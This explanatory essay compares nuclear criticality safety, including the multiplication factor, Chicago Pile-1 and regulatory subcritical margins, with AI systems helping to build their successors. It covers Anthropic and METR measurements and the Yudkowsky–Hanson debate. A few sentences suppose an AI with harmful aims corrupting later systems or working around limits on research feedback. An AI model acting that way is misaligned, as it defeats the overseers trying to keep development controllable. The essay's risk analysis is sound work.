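# Nuclear criticality safety limits as a model for keeping AI self-improvement below a self-sustaining level

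## What a chain reaction and AI research feedback have in common

Nuclear criticality safety is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent accidental chain reactions wherever people handle uranium, plutonium and similar materials outside a reactor. It developed in the 1940s around the multiplication factor (k), which determines whether a chain reaction dies out or grows. Artificial intelligence (AI) research feedback, also called recursive self-improvement, is the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then help build still better ones. In both cases, each round supplies what the next round needs, and a modest change in the yield per round can determine whether the process fades or sustains itself.

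### Fission, generations and the multiplication factor

An atom of uranium-235 can split when its nucleus absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and, on average, between two and three neutrons. When some of those neutrons split other uranium-235 nuclei, they start a chain reaction. Fissile materials are those that can sustain such a reaction, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

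Some neutrons cause another fission, some escape through the surface of the material, and others are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, gives the net result as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. A generation is the neutrons produced by one round of fissions. A system that starts with N neutrons has N × kⁿ after n generations.

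Suppose a container of uranium solution holds 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.9. The next generation has 900 neutrons, the one after that has 810, and after 50 generations about 5 remain. If k is 1.1, the same 1,000 neutrons become 1,100, then 1,210, and after 50 generations about 117,000. The table gives the number of neutrons that descend from the first 1,000 at several values of k.

| k | State | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
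|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Subcritical | 349 | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | Subcritical | 904 | 605 | 366 |
| 1 | Critical | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | Supercritical | 1,105 | 1,645 | 2,705 |
| 1.1 | Supercritical | 2,594 | about 117,000 | about 13.8 million |

A system is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1 and supercritical when k is above 1. "Critical" here means only that the reaction holds steady, without the suggestion of an emergency that the word carries in ordinary speech.

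Subcritical material still amplifies the neutrons that reach it from outside, however. At k = 0.9, the original 1,000 neutrons and all their descendants add up to 10,000 before the chain dies out, because the total is the starting number divided by 1 − k. At k = 0.99, the total is 100,000. The amplification grows steeply as k approaches 1, but a subcritical system cannot sustain the reaction without an outside supply of neutrons.

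The value of k depends on how the material is arranged as well as how much there is. A compact lump loses fewer neutrons through its surface than a thin sheet of the same mass. Hydrogen, which is plentiful in water and plastics, slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Surrounding material can reflect escaping neutrons back inside. The physicist Hugh Paxton describes some of the first experiments on these effects in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a collection of course notes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In early 1946, a team from the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wanted to know what would happen if enriched uranium built up inside the plant's equipment. The team stacked one-inch cubes containing uranium, mixed in plastic blocks to supply hydrogen, and placed paraffin around part of the stack as a reflector. In another experiment that year,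 the amount of plutonium stayed the same, but reflector material that should have come down gradually slipped into place around it. The accident killed Louis Slotin, who had advised the Oak Ridge team.

### What criticality safety covers

A nuclear reactor is meant to go critical. Its operators hold k at 1 to keep the power steady and let k rise slightly above 1 to raise the power, which they can do because a small share of the neutrons appears seconds late. A fuel plant must prevent a chain reaction. Its workers dissolve, purify, cast, machine and store fissile material, and k needs to stay below 1 at every stage, even when somebody makes a mistake.

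Paxton gives the usual definition of criticality safety as "the art of avoiding a nuclear excursion", or burst of fission power, but considers it more exact to define it as protection against the consequences of an excursion. In January 1961, an excursion at a chemical processing plant in Idaho had trivial consequences because the process was shielded and confined. A plant can achieve this protection by making an excursion very unlikely, or by tolerating a somewhat higher chance of one behind thick walls. Paxton also objects to any claim that controls "ensure" safety, because people who believe a risk has vanished stop working to keep it low.

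Most plants depend on prevention. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists 22 accidents in process plants separately from 38 in reactors and critical experiments, partly because the protection available to staff differs. In a foreword to the review, Paxton recalls accidental bursts during remote experiments at Los Alamos that harmed nobody because the operators were a quarter of a mile from the equipment. Workers in a process plant may stand beside the vessel, so neither distance nor shielding protects them if the limits on mass, shape or concentration fail.

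### How AI systems help to build AI systems

The feedback loop in AI development operates through ordinary research work. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up computing infrastructure and overseeing the training run, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

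AI systems can now take part in most of this work. They write and debug the software that trains a new model. They run experiments, such as training a small model with one change in its method and comparing it with an unchanged version. They make training data by writing problems with worked solutions or grading other models' answers. They also suggest changes to the next model's design or training method. Once the developer has trained that model, staff use it for the same tasks, which completes one cycle of the feedback loop.

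Parts of the loop are older than today's chatbots. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback, cites a 2016 project that used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 project that used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of those networks. AI now helps with a much wider range of research work. At Anthropic, early chatbots supplied short pieces of code that engineers copied by hand. Coding agents, which can edit files on their own, followed in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company said it had not reached the full loop, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

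The share of work that AI systems do is hard to express in one figure, but Anthropic has tried, using a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). In August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90 percent of the work was at least collaborative, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The increase since February is too large to dismiss as noise, but ratings by the company's own model are weaker evidence than an outside count would be.

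An outside assessment followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing resources, staffing and employee surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) also discloses that readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

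Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that research labor must speed up around tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. (Cotra is a colleague of the evaluators at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods, and AI research help improves only the methods. If computing power grows as before, the methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because the easy ideas are found first and later ones take more work. The estimate rests on simple assumptions, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

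In the calculation, much of the extra labor from one round goes into waiting for experiments or solving harder problems, so it doesn't add capability in the next. These losses are roughly analogous to neutrons escaping or being absorbed. Research labor can therefore speed up greatly even if the loop would fade without human contributions, much as a subcritical assembly can amplify an outside supply of neutrons many times over.

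### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme form of this loop in 1965, when no machine could take any real part in it. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the repetition that Good left implicit, in which a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor.

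Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, as the neutron example helps to show. Each machine may improve on the last while the improvements shrink. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent more capable than the original, the second is 5 percent more capable than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. Capability would never rise much more than 21 percent above its starting point. Good's conclusion needs a further premise about the size of each gain compared with the one before.

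For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly. The term covers cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. It also covers loops that lead to an explosion, loops that speed up progress by a fixed multiple, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

### Could AI development stay below a self-sustaining level?

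There are reasons to want a limit well short of an explosion. According to the same study, feedback could speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between one model and the next would leave fewer chances to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A single AI system with harmful aims could corrupt every system built after it. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a decisive lead.

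A fuel plant prevents a runaway chain reaction by keeping k below 1 by a safety margin. Could AI development stay below a self-sustaining level in the same way, with AI systems doing useful research in a loop that still needs people to keep it going?

To set such a limit, a developer or regulator would first need a quantity that shows when the loop becomes self-sustaining, and nobody has yet measured a counterpart to k for AI research. They would also need to know roughly how far off a measurement or forecast of that quantity might be, because the safety margin must be at least as large as the error. They would then need to know what they can restrict, such as computing power for experiments or the share of research that AI systems may carry out, and how much each restriction lowers the quantity. Finally, they would need to know how long one turn of the loop takes and whether that leaves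 enough time to notice and correct a mistake.

Paxton recounts that engineers designed the wartime nuclear plants without guidance on criticality safety, because the necessary experiments had to wait for supplies of enriched uranium and plutonium. At Hanford, in Washington State, a generous design allowed the staff of the fuel processing plant to operate conservatively until they had data, and then to adopt more realistic limits. But the engineers already knew which quantity they had to keep below 1 and what kind of experiment they needed to learn more about it.

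## The comparison between a chain reaction and machine self-improvement, from Turing to today

Physicists at Columbia University began measuring k in July 1941 to find out whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Nine years later, the mathematician Alan Turing borrowed the idea to ask a question about machine thinking. Later writers applied the comparison to machine self-improvement and relied on it much more heavily.

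### Turing's subcritical minds

Turing was answering an old objection from Ada Lovelace that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a person can put an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile (the early name for a reactor) of less than critical size. A neutron that enters such a pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile.

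Most human minds seemed subcritical to Turing, because an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, one idea can lead to further ideas that form a whole theory. He judged animals' minds to be clearly subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

In this passage, ideas multiply while the mind that has them stays the same. A machine could be supercritical in Turing's sense without being able to build a better machine. Anthropic's agents, which can turn one instruction into hours of work for other agents, arguably meet his description already, although the company still needs people to develop the next model. When Turing discussed how machines might improve, he described a human experimenter who would teach a simple "child machine", change it and keep the changes that helped. He also made only a modest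 claim for the pile comparison, calling it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to the later use. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes a 1966 passage in which von Neumann describes a "critical size" of complexity for machines that build machines. The process degenerates below that size, while above it each machine can produce others more complex than itself.

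### The Chicago Pile-1 run

Most of the recent versions of the comparison use Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built in a racquets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the finished pile had 57 layers and contained 771,000 pounds of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons, and every other layer held uranium.

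Days before the run, Fermi could use measurements to predict, almost to the brick, where the pile's reaction would become self-sustaining. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the project had already built 30 smaller subcritical piles. Measurements on the half-finished pile then showed that its critical size was somewhat smaller than the design had assumed, so a crew that followed the original plan without measuring would have built past that size.

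On December 2, 1942, control rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction subcritical. The physicist George Weil pulled the last rod out in steps. After each step, the neutron count rose and then leveled off where Fermi had predicted. This was subcritical amplification, which grows as k nears 1. Shortly before lunch, an automatic safety rod dropped in because someone had set its trip point too low. In mid-afternoon, Fermi ordered the last control rod out another foot and predicted that the recorded neutron count would climb and "not level off".

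The neutron count doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, until Fermi had the reaction shut down. Fourteen doublings multiply the starting level by 16,384, which *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* rounds to 16,000. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published this account online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The multiplication factor was only 1.0006, and the growth was slow enough to follow by eye only because a few neutrons appear late.

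### From neutrons to self-improvement

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to machines that redesign themselves. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) used the pile to suggest that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after passing a critical threshold. He returned to the pile that autumn in a written debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes a cycle as a process whose output feeds back into its input. A cycle can change abruptly, though people may expect it to behave smoothly because the same step repeats. Adding one more brick to the pile, or pulling the control rod out one more foot, can take k from 0.9994 to 1.0006.

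In the same post Yudkowsky pointed out where the comparison fails. Physicists can count neutrons because they are interchangeable, but discoveries differ from one another and have no common unit. A programmer also cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. He suggested taking a broad enough view to overlook these differences and asking what an AI's average multiplication factor is.

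Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated k as a return on investment. The question became how much further improvement an AI gets from putting its improvements back into its own design. With k below 1 the result is a "fizzle". Slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth at a pace that gives people some chance to react, and far above 1 comes Good's explosion. A footnote says that he intends no argument by analogy and uses the pile only as a simple process to start from. Even so, the comparison suggests an argument with four premises:

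1. What one round of AI research produces goes into the next round.
2. The gain per round has a threshold, below which improvement fades and above which it sustains itself.
3. The outcome differs sharply between the two sides.
4. Small steps can carry the process across.

If all four hold, a developer who expects the next step to resemble the last could cross the threshold by surprise.

### How much of the output feeds back

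AI systems now write code and training data for their successors, so the dispute is now about how strong this feedback is rather than whether it exists. Yudkowsky and Hanson were already arguing about its strength in 2008. Hanson observed that many important innovations had widened the range of things people could change and so helped them improve everything else, yet the growth rate had very rarely changed. He asked why only changes to a mind's own architecture should count as "recursive".

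Yudkowsky answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted to build tools that would help people build better tools. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 percent, because the hard part of writing is thinking. An organization also relies on progress made elsewhere. If it produces only 1 percent of the technical progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work adds 0.5 percent to the total. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile in which only 1 percent of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

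This arithmetic also supports Hanson. In the view that Yudkowsky attributes to him (without Hanson's confirmation), the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as if its k were slightly above 1. Any single AI would contribute a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, so AI would speed up the whole economy gradually, and no one machine would be the source of the growth. Hanson still predicted that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

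METR's tentative finding that AI help explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic counts against the "tiny fraction" part of this view, since a single developer can already see the feedback in its own results. The rest of the view may still be right, because developers depend on chips from outside and learn from one another's methods. If so, a cap on each developer's feedback might not be enough. Similarly, two vessels of uranium solution can each be subcritical alone but go critical side by side, because neutrons that escape from one enter the other.

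Yudkowsky also proposed a way to test how strong a feedback loop is. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagines Intel's engineers designing the next chip on computers from 1998, or on sealed computers from 2018. If the old machines would barely slow them down, feedback contributes little to progress in chips. Yudkowsky, who didn't work at Intel, didn't know the answer. An AI developer could run a similar test today by giving some of its research teams last year's models.

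A reader of the debate raised a further difference, which is that office workers with better tools may use them for something other than making tools, a choice neutrons don't have. Developers likewise decide how much AI labor goes into AI research, so they can set a limit that has no counterpart in uranium. But an AI system with aims of its own might work around a restriction, whereas uranium bricks, as Yudkowsky notes, don't push a control rod back out.

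### Whether the gain per round has a threshold

The clearest examples of machines that improve themselves are all subcritical. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) considers an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the time saved to find further optimizations. The total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 and the total never exceeds 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25 percent.

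EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, had a wider self-improvement loop. It used rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and could change all its rules, including the ones for changing rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements triggered too few new improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own, different explanation.

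Some doubters expect every such loop to fade. In the fizzle scenario, improvement grows only as the logarithm of the work done. Using base 2, 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of 9.97. If the AI adds that improvement to its next round of work, the improvement rises only to 9.98, and further rounds hardly change it. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case from everyday computing ("foom" is slang for an explosive takeoff). Its writer once added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer and decades later added 2,048 megabytes to another. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times larger, but both doubled the computer's memory and helped about equally.

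Soares and Yudkowsky answer the general form of this objection in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. They argue that every real process stops somewhere, but not necessarily at a harmless level. A supernova, for example, is dangerous even though it can't become infinitely hot. The argument is sound, but it shows only that an explosion could be large if k exceeds 1. Compilers and EURISKO show that a closed loop can easily have k below 1. Neither side can infer from these cases what k is for a company where thousands of AI agents and human researchers work on the next model.

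### How sharply the two sides differ

The contrast between 0.9994 and 1.0006 depends on repetition. This table follows 1,000 neutrons and their descendants at both values.

| Generations | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 994 | 1,006 |
| 100 | 942 | 1,062 |
| 1,000 | 549 | 1,822 |
| 10,000 | 2 | about 403,000 |

Neutrons pass through thousands of generations in a short time. If one generation of AI means one new model, ten generations at these values would leave a difference of about 1 percent, which nobody could detect. Values of k below and above 1 would produce visibly different results within ten generations only if they were well away from 1. At 0.5 almost nothing would remain by then, and at 1.5 the starting amount would have grown 58-fold.

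A subcritical loop can still amplify the work put into it. With k = 0.9, it could in principle multiply the effect of human researchers' work tenfold. Safety research might not keep up with progress at that pace, so a limit that only kept k below 1 could still be too loose.

### Approaching the threshold in small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also debated Yudkowsky, expects developers to have AI that is poor at AI research, then AI that is mediocre at it, before they have any that is excellent. He expects each stage to speed up research somewhat, so society should see the acceleration build. Anthropic's progression from chatbots to coding agents fits this order so far.

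Yudkowsky replies that progress can be smooth on some graph and abrupt in its effects. If an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, it reaches 8 after four years, and hardly anyone outside the field has reason to care. It reaches 73 after six years and 219 after seven. The growth rate never changes, but most of the practical consequences arrive in the last year or two.

Chicago Pile-1 fits both descriptions. Fermi approached criticality through a series of visible, harmless steps, yet crossing it still changed how the pile behaved. Christiano's weaker systems therefore give some protection, since developers have time to study them, but how much developers learn depends on whether they know what to look for. Fermi had a theory that connected the pile's leveling-off points to k, so he could tell how near he was to criticality. AI developers have no such theory, so they can't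 tell whether a doubling in the pace of progress means the threshold is close or still far away.

### One variable or two

A pile has two separate variables, k and the number of neutrons. The arrangement of uranium, graphite and rods sets k, which determines whether the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. Adding neutrons makes the pile more radioactive but doesn't change whether it will run away. In the simplest models of self-improvement, the only variable is intelligence, which determines its own rate of growth. Von Neumann's critical size works in the same way, since a machine's complexity determines whether its products are better or worse.

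Because of this difference, one critic prefers the comparison with fire, in which the reaction produces the heat that keeps it going. Fermi explained the pile in a 1952 newspaper article, which the U.S. Department of Energy reprints, by comparing it to a rubbish heap that catches fire.

The number of neutrons N in a pile near criticality grows at roughly (k − 1) × N / T, where T is the length of a generation and k is set from outside the equation. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky describes recursion as the step from y = F(t), where capability y depends on time, to dy/dt = F(y), where the speed of improvement depends on the capability already reached. If F(y) is proportional to y, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of y, capability would become infinite in a finite time, so the equation must fail before then. If F levels off, growth stops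 accelerating, and Yudkowsky expected most AIs to stall in this way. Hanson replied that it was an open question which kinds of AI would have this extra recursion.

A reactor's power can change k, which narrows the gap between reactors and self-improving AI. Engineers can design a reactor so that overheating slows the chain reaction, but Chernobyl's design allowed rising power to increase k. Chicago Pile-1 ran at too low a power for such effects to matter, so a self-improving AI is more like a hot reactor than like Fermi's pile.

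A fixed limit is harder to defend for AI self-improvement than for a nuclear pile, because improvements in the AI may change the feedback factor. A cold pile with k at 0.95 stays at 0.95 until someone moves a brick or a rod. AI research feedback at 0.95 would keep producing better AI with human help, and the better AI might raise the factor for the next round. The factor might also fall as the easy ideas run out. A margin that was wide enough for one model might therefore be too narrow for its successor, and somebody would have to measure it again. Developers can hold computing power and human staff fixed while capability changes, so these inputs provide a second variable of sorts.

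### Many kinds of self-improvement

A one-variable model assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared unambiguously, as a neutron count can. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can say in general whether a new version of an AI is better than the old one, since most changes improve it in some areas and worsen it in others. If one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, it is unclear which is the more capable AI.

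Yampolskiy also separates several processes that the word "self-improvement" covers. A system that buys more memory runs better but gets no better at improving itself. A program that tunes its own settings soon exhausts the easy gains. Only a system that can repeatedly replace its methods with fundamentally better ones fits the idea of an explosion, and no such system existed in 2015. He calls improvement by mixed teams of people and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, and today's AI companies mostly fall into this category. Errors may also pass from one version to the next, unlike in a pile, where a neutron from the hundredth generation is as good as one from the first. A flaw too small to notice can build on earlier flaws until the system misjudges the quality of its successors.

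The writer Alexey Turchin divides self-improvement into six levels: hardware, learning, code, goals, the number of copies and the resources an AI controls. He expects diminishing returns on each level, but thinks that gains on different levels may multiply one another. An AI could then become very powerful even if no single loop had k above 1. Turchin also objects that an intelligence score is only a measurement, so a higher score doesn't itself cause further gains in the way that neutrons physically cause more neutrons.

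Machine self-improvement requires testing, a delay that chain reactions don't have. Turchin reports that a developer needs more than 10,000 games, which take a home computer about a day, to confirm that a new chess program is about 1 percent better than the old one. Even a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950, with no draws, is only one standard deviation from an even split. AI systems with more abilities need more tests, so each round of improvement could take longer than the last. Automated testing reduces this delay for tasks with clear answers, such as chess or code that must pass a check. The objection remains strong for research judgment, where the value of a decision may take months to show.

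### What Fermi understood

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that Chicago Pile-1 was safe because Fermi understood the process, even though the experiment was alarming by modern standards. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* recounts that he ran it in the middle of a major city, in a building with no containment, and that Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the laboratory, hadn't asked the university's president for permission. But Fermi knew about delayed neutrons and how far he could raise k, and he stopped there. A crew with thick rulebooks and no understanding of uranium could have killed itself. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that AI is more dangerous, because nobody can model it even a fraction as well.

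They play down the safeguards Fermi had. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the pile had an emergency rod as well as the automatic one. The emergency rod was attached to a weighted rope, and the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut a second rope that held it out. Three men stood above the pile, ready to flood it with cadmium solution if the rods failed. Each group rehearsed its part. These precautions would have mattered if Fermi had been wrong, but they also depended on physics, because the team had to know that cadmium absorbs neutrons and that people would have time to act.

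Soares and Yudkowsky concede that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy because its designers wrongly believed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert. A comparable surprise in Fermi's Chicago reactor, such as an unknown effect that raised k to 1.02 as the neutron count climbed, could have made the reaction grow too fast for anyone to stop with a bucket of cadmium solution. People can miss gaps in their own understanding, which is a reason to want both a theory and a safety margin.

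Readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* disagreed over which side of the 2008 debate resembled Fermi. One chose Hanson because he had an established body of theory and a definite forecast. Another replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism, confirmed by experiment, while Hanson had only fitted a rough trend to a few historical events. The same reader added that Yudkowsky hadn't produced a mathematical model either. AI developers now have far more data than Hanson or Yudkowsky had, including results from experiments on small models, which are much like Fermi's 30 small piles. Each pile helped Fermi estimate k for the next, but nobody has yet established which measurement on a small AI model would help estimate the equivalent of k for AI research.

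## How a subcritical margin is set

Fermi used his small piles to correct his estimate of k before he built one large enough to run. Engineers who design uranium and plutonium plants have a harder version of the problem, because they can't find the critical point of a storage tank by filling it until it goes critical. Instead they calculate k with a computer program, run the same program on assemblies that experimenters have measured, and see how far off it tends to be. They then set an upper subcritical limit, the highest calculated k they will accept as safe:

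upper subcritical limit = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − added margin

The bias is the program's average error, which is negative if the program tends to underestimate k. The bias uncertainty accounts for having only a limited number of experiments from which to estimate that error. The added margin covers mistakes that nobody has found yet.

### The worst credible arrangement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires US plants that enrich uranium or make reactor fuel to keep every process subcritical under "normal and credible abnormal conditions". The analyst therefore starts with what could go wrong. Workers might put too much uranium in a vessel, a sprinkler might flood a storage room, or solution might leak into a wider container. *REGDOC-2.4.3*, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's document on criticality requirements, defines a condition as credible if it would occur at least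 once in a million years.

The analyst enters the worst of these arrangements into the program, which usually follows a large number of simulated neutrons one at a time. At each step, the program uses measured probabilities to pick at random whether the neutron escapes, causes a fission or is absorbed by a nucleus that doesn't split. This randomness makes k vary slightly between runs, so the analyst adds twice the statistical uncertainty to the result.

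Where a detail might vary, the analyst assumes a value that gives a high k. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006), written for the staff who review license applications, gives common examples. An analyst may assume the most reactive concentration of uranium in a solution, ignore neutron absorbers in the surrounding structure, or model the equipment as surrounded by at least an inch of close-fitting reflector. Such assumptions generally put the calculated k at least several percent above the real one.

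A low k under normal conditions is weak evidence of safety. A vessel of dry uranium dioxide powder can be far below critical but become critical if water is added. By contrast, natural uranium in ordinary water can have a k close to 1 but never above it. Similarly, a low feedback factor in AI research would offer little assurance if one plausible change, such as a better training method, could raise it sharply.

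### Testing the program on benchmark experiments

A benchmark experiment is a critical assembly that experimenters have measured and described, with outside review, in enough detail for others to model it. Its real k is very nearly 1 because the experimenters adjusted the assembly until the chain reaction held steady. If the program gives 0.995, its error is −0.005.

Some of the oldest experiments can still serve this purpose. In Schlesser's course notes, Paxton reports that the program KENO later calculated k = 0.999 for one of the stacks of uranium cubes that the Oak Ridge team built in 1946. Dranga and Masala used more recent nuclear data in *Validation of KENO V.a* and found biases below 0.002 for most of the systems they tested.

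A small error on one system doesn't guarantee a small error on another. Most of the error in modern programs comes from the measured probabilities of what a neutron will do, and different probabilities matter when the mixture of materials or the range of neutron energies changes. The analyst therefore picks benchmarks that resemble the plant's process in fissile material, neutron energy, and the substances that slow or absorb neutrons. Overall shape usually matters less. Software can score the resemblance on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document* (2006), an earlier draft of the same guidance, treated a score of 0.95 or more as very high similarity and did not accept a score below 0.90 as proof of high similarity.

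The bias is the average error over the chosen benchmarks. If the error changes steadily with some property, such as the share of uranium-235, the analyst fits a line and uses it to estimate the bias for the plant's own material. The scatter of the errors gives the bias uncertainty. The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, a 2025 manual by scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, multiplies the scatter by a factor that shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows. This gives 95 percent confidence that the resulting allowance covers at least 95 percent of similar systems.

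This factor assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. If they don't, the analyst can use the lowest benchmark result as the bound, but needs at least 59 benchmarks for 95 percent confidence. The chance that 59 random results all miss the lowest 5 percent is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for 58 results. With 30 benchmarks, the confidence is only 78.5 percent, and the manual adds a penalty of 0.02 in k. According to the manual, the earlier guides from which it took the penalties never documented where the numbers came from. The manual still uses them because they are large compared with the errors of modern programs.

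Experiments from one series often share fuel, reflectors and equipment, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated experiments. The standard formulas treat them as independent and therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst runs the program on 50 benchmarks and gets an average k of 0.995, so the bias is −0.005. The scatter, including the experimenters' measurement error, is 0.0048. Multiplying it by 2.065, the factor for 50 benchmarks, gives a bias uncertainty of about 0.010. Reducing 1 by 0.005 for the bias and 0.010 for its uncertainty leaves 0.985. A critical system similar to the benchmarks would almost always have a calculated k above 0.985, so a lower result is good evidence that such a system is subcritical.

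The analyst then subtracts an added margin of 0.05:

1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.05 = 0.935

If the worst credible arrangement of a tank gives k = 0.928 with a statistical uncertainty of 0.001, the analyst compares 0.930 with the limit, and the tank passes. If the program gives 0.934, the total is 0.936 and the tank fails. The plant could then make the tank narrower or allow less uranium in it.

The next table keeps the same bias, scatter and added margin and changes only the number of benchmarks.

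| Benchmarks | Factor | Bias uncertainty | Upper subcritical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.911 | 0.014 | 0.931 |
| 50 | 2.065 | 0.010 | 0.935 |
| 275 | 1.807 | 0.009 | 0.936 |

More experiments soon stop helping much, provided that they all resemble the plant's process.

If the program overestimated k by 0.005 on average, the formula would allow a higher limit, but the NRC generally doesn't let plants raise the limit because of an error in the safe direction. The analyst would set the bias to zero and get a limit of 0.940.

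### The margin for unknown errors

The added margin is by far the largest of the three deductions in the example, and no formula determines its size. The industry calls it the "administrative margin" or the "arbitrary margin", according to the NRC's 2006 guidance. It covers calculation errors that the comparison with benchmarks did not reveal. Separate allowances have to cover a worker's mistake or a faulty scale.

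For plants that handle uranium with a low share of uranium-235, the NRC has usually accepted a margin of 0.05 without a detailed argument, provided the plant has properly tested its criticality program against enough similar experiments and its process doesn't involve unfamiliar materials. A smaller margin needs a stronger case. The NRC recommends never going below 0.02, because physicists generally know the nuclear data to no better than 1 or 2 percent, and programmers have found mistakes in criticality programs that changed k by a similar amount.

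Highly enriched uranium has no standard margin. Its k is more sensitive to changes in mass or water content, and the NRC's draft gives this as the reason plants that handle it have had larger margins. The draft also notes that physicists know the data for uranium-235 better than those for uranium-238, which favors a smaller margin, so reviewers have to weigh the two considerations.

Companies have an incentive to reduce the margin because it limits how much material they can store and process. By 2006 they were asking for smaller margins. At the same time, faster computers were allowing more realistic models, which removed some of the hidden safety that crude assumptions had provided. Some companies argued that their margin was enough because a second statistical method gave a less restrictive limit. The NRC rejected this argument because both methods could miss the same systematic error.

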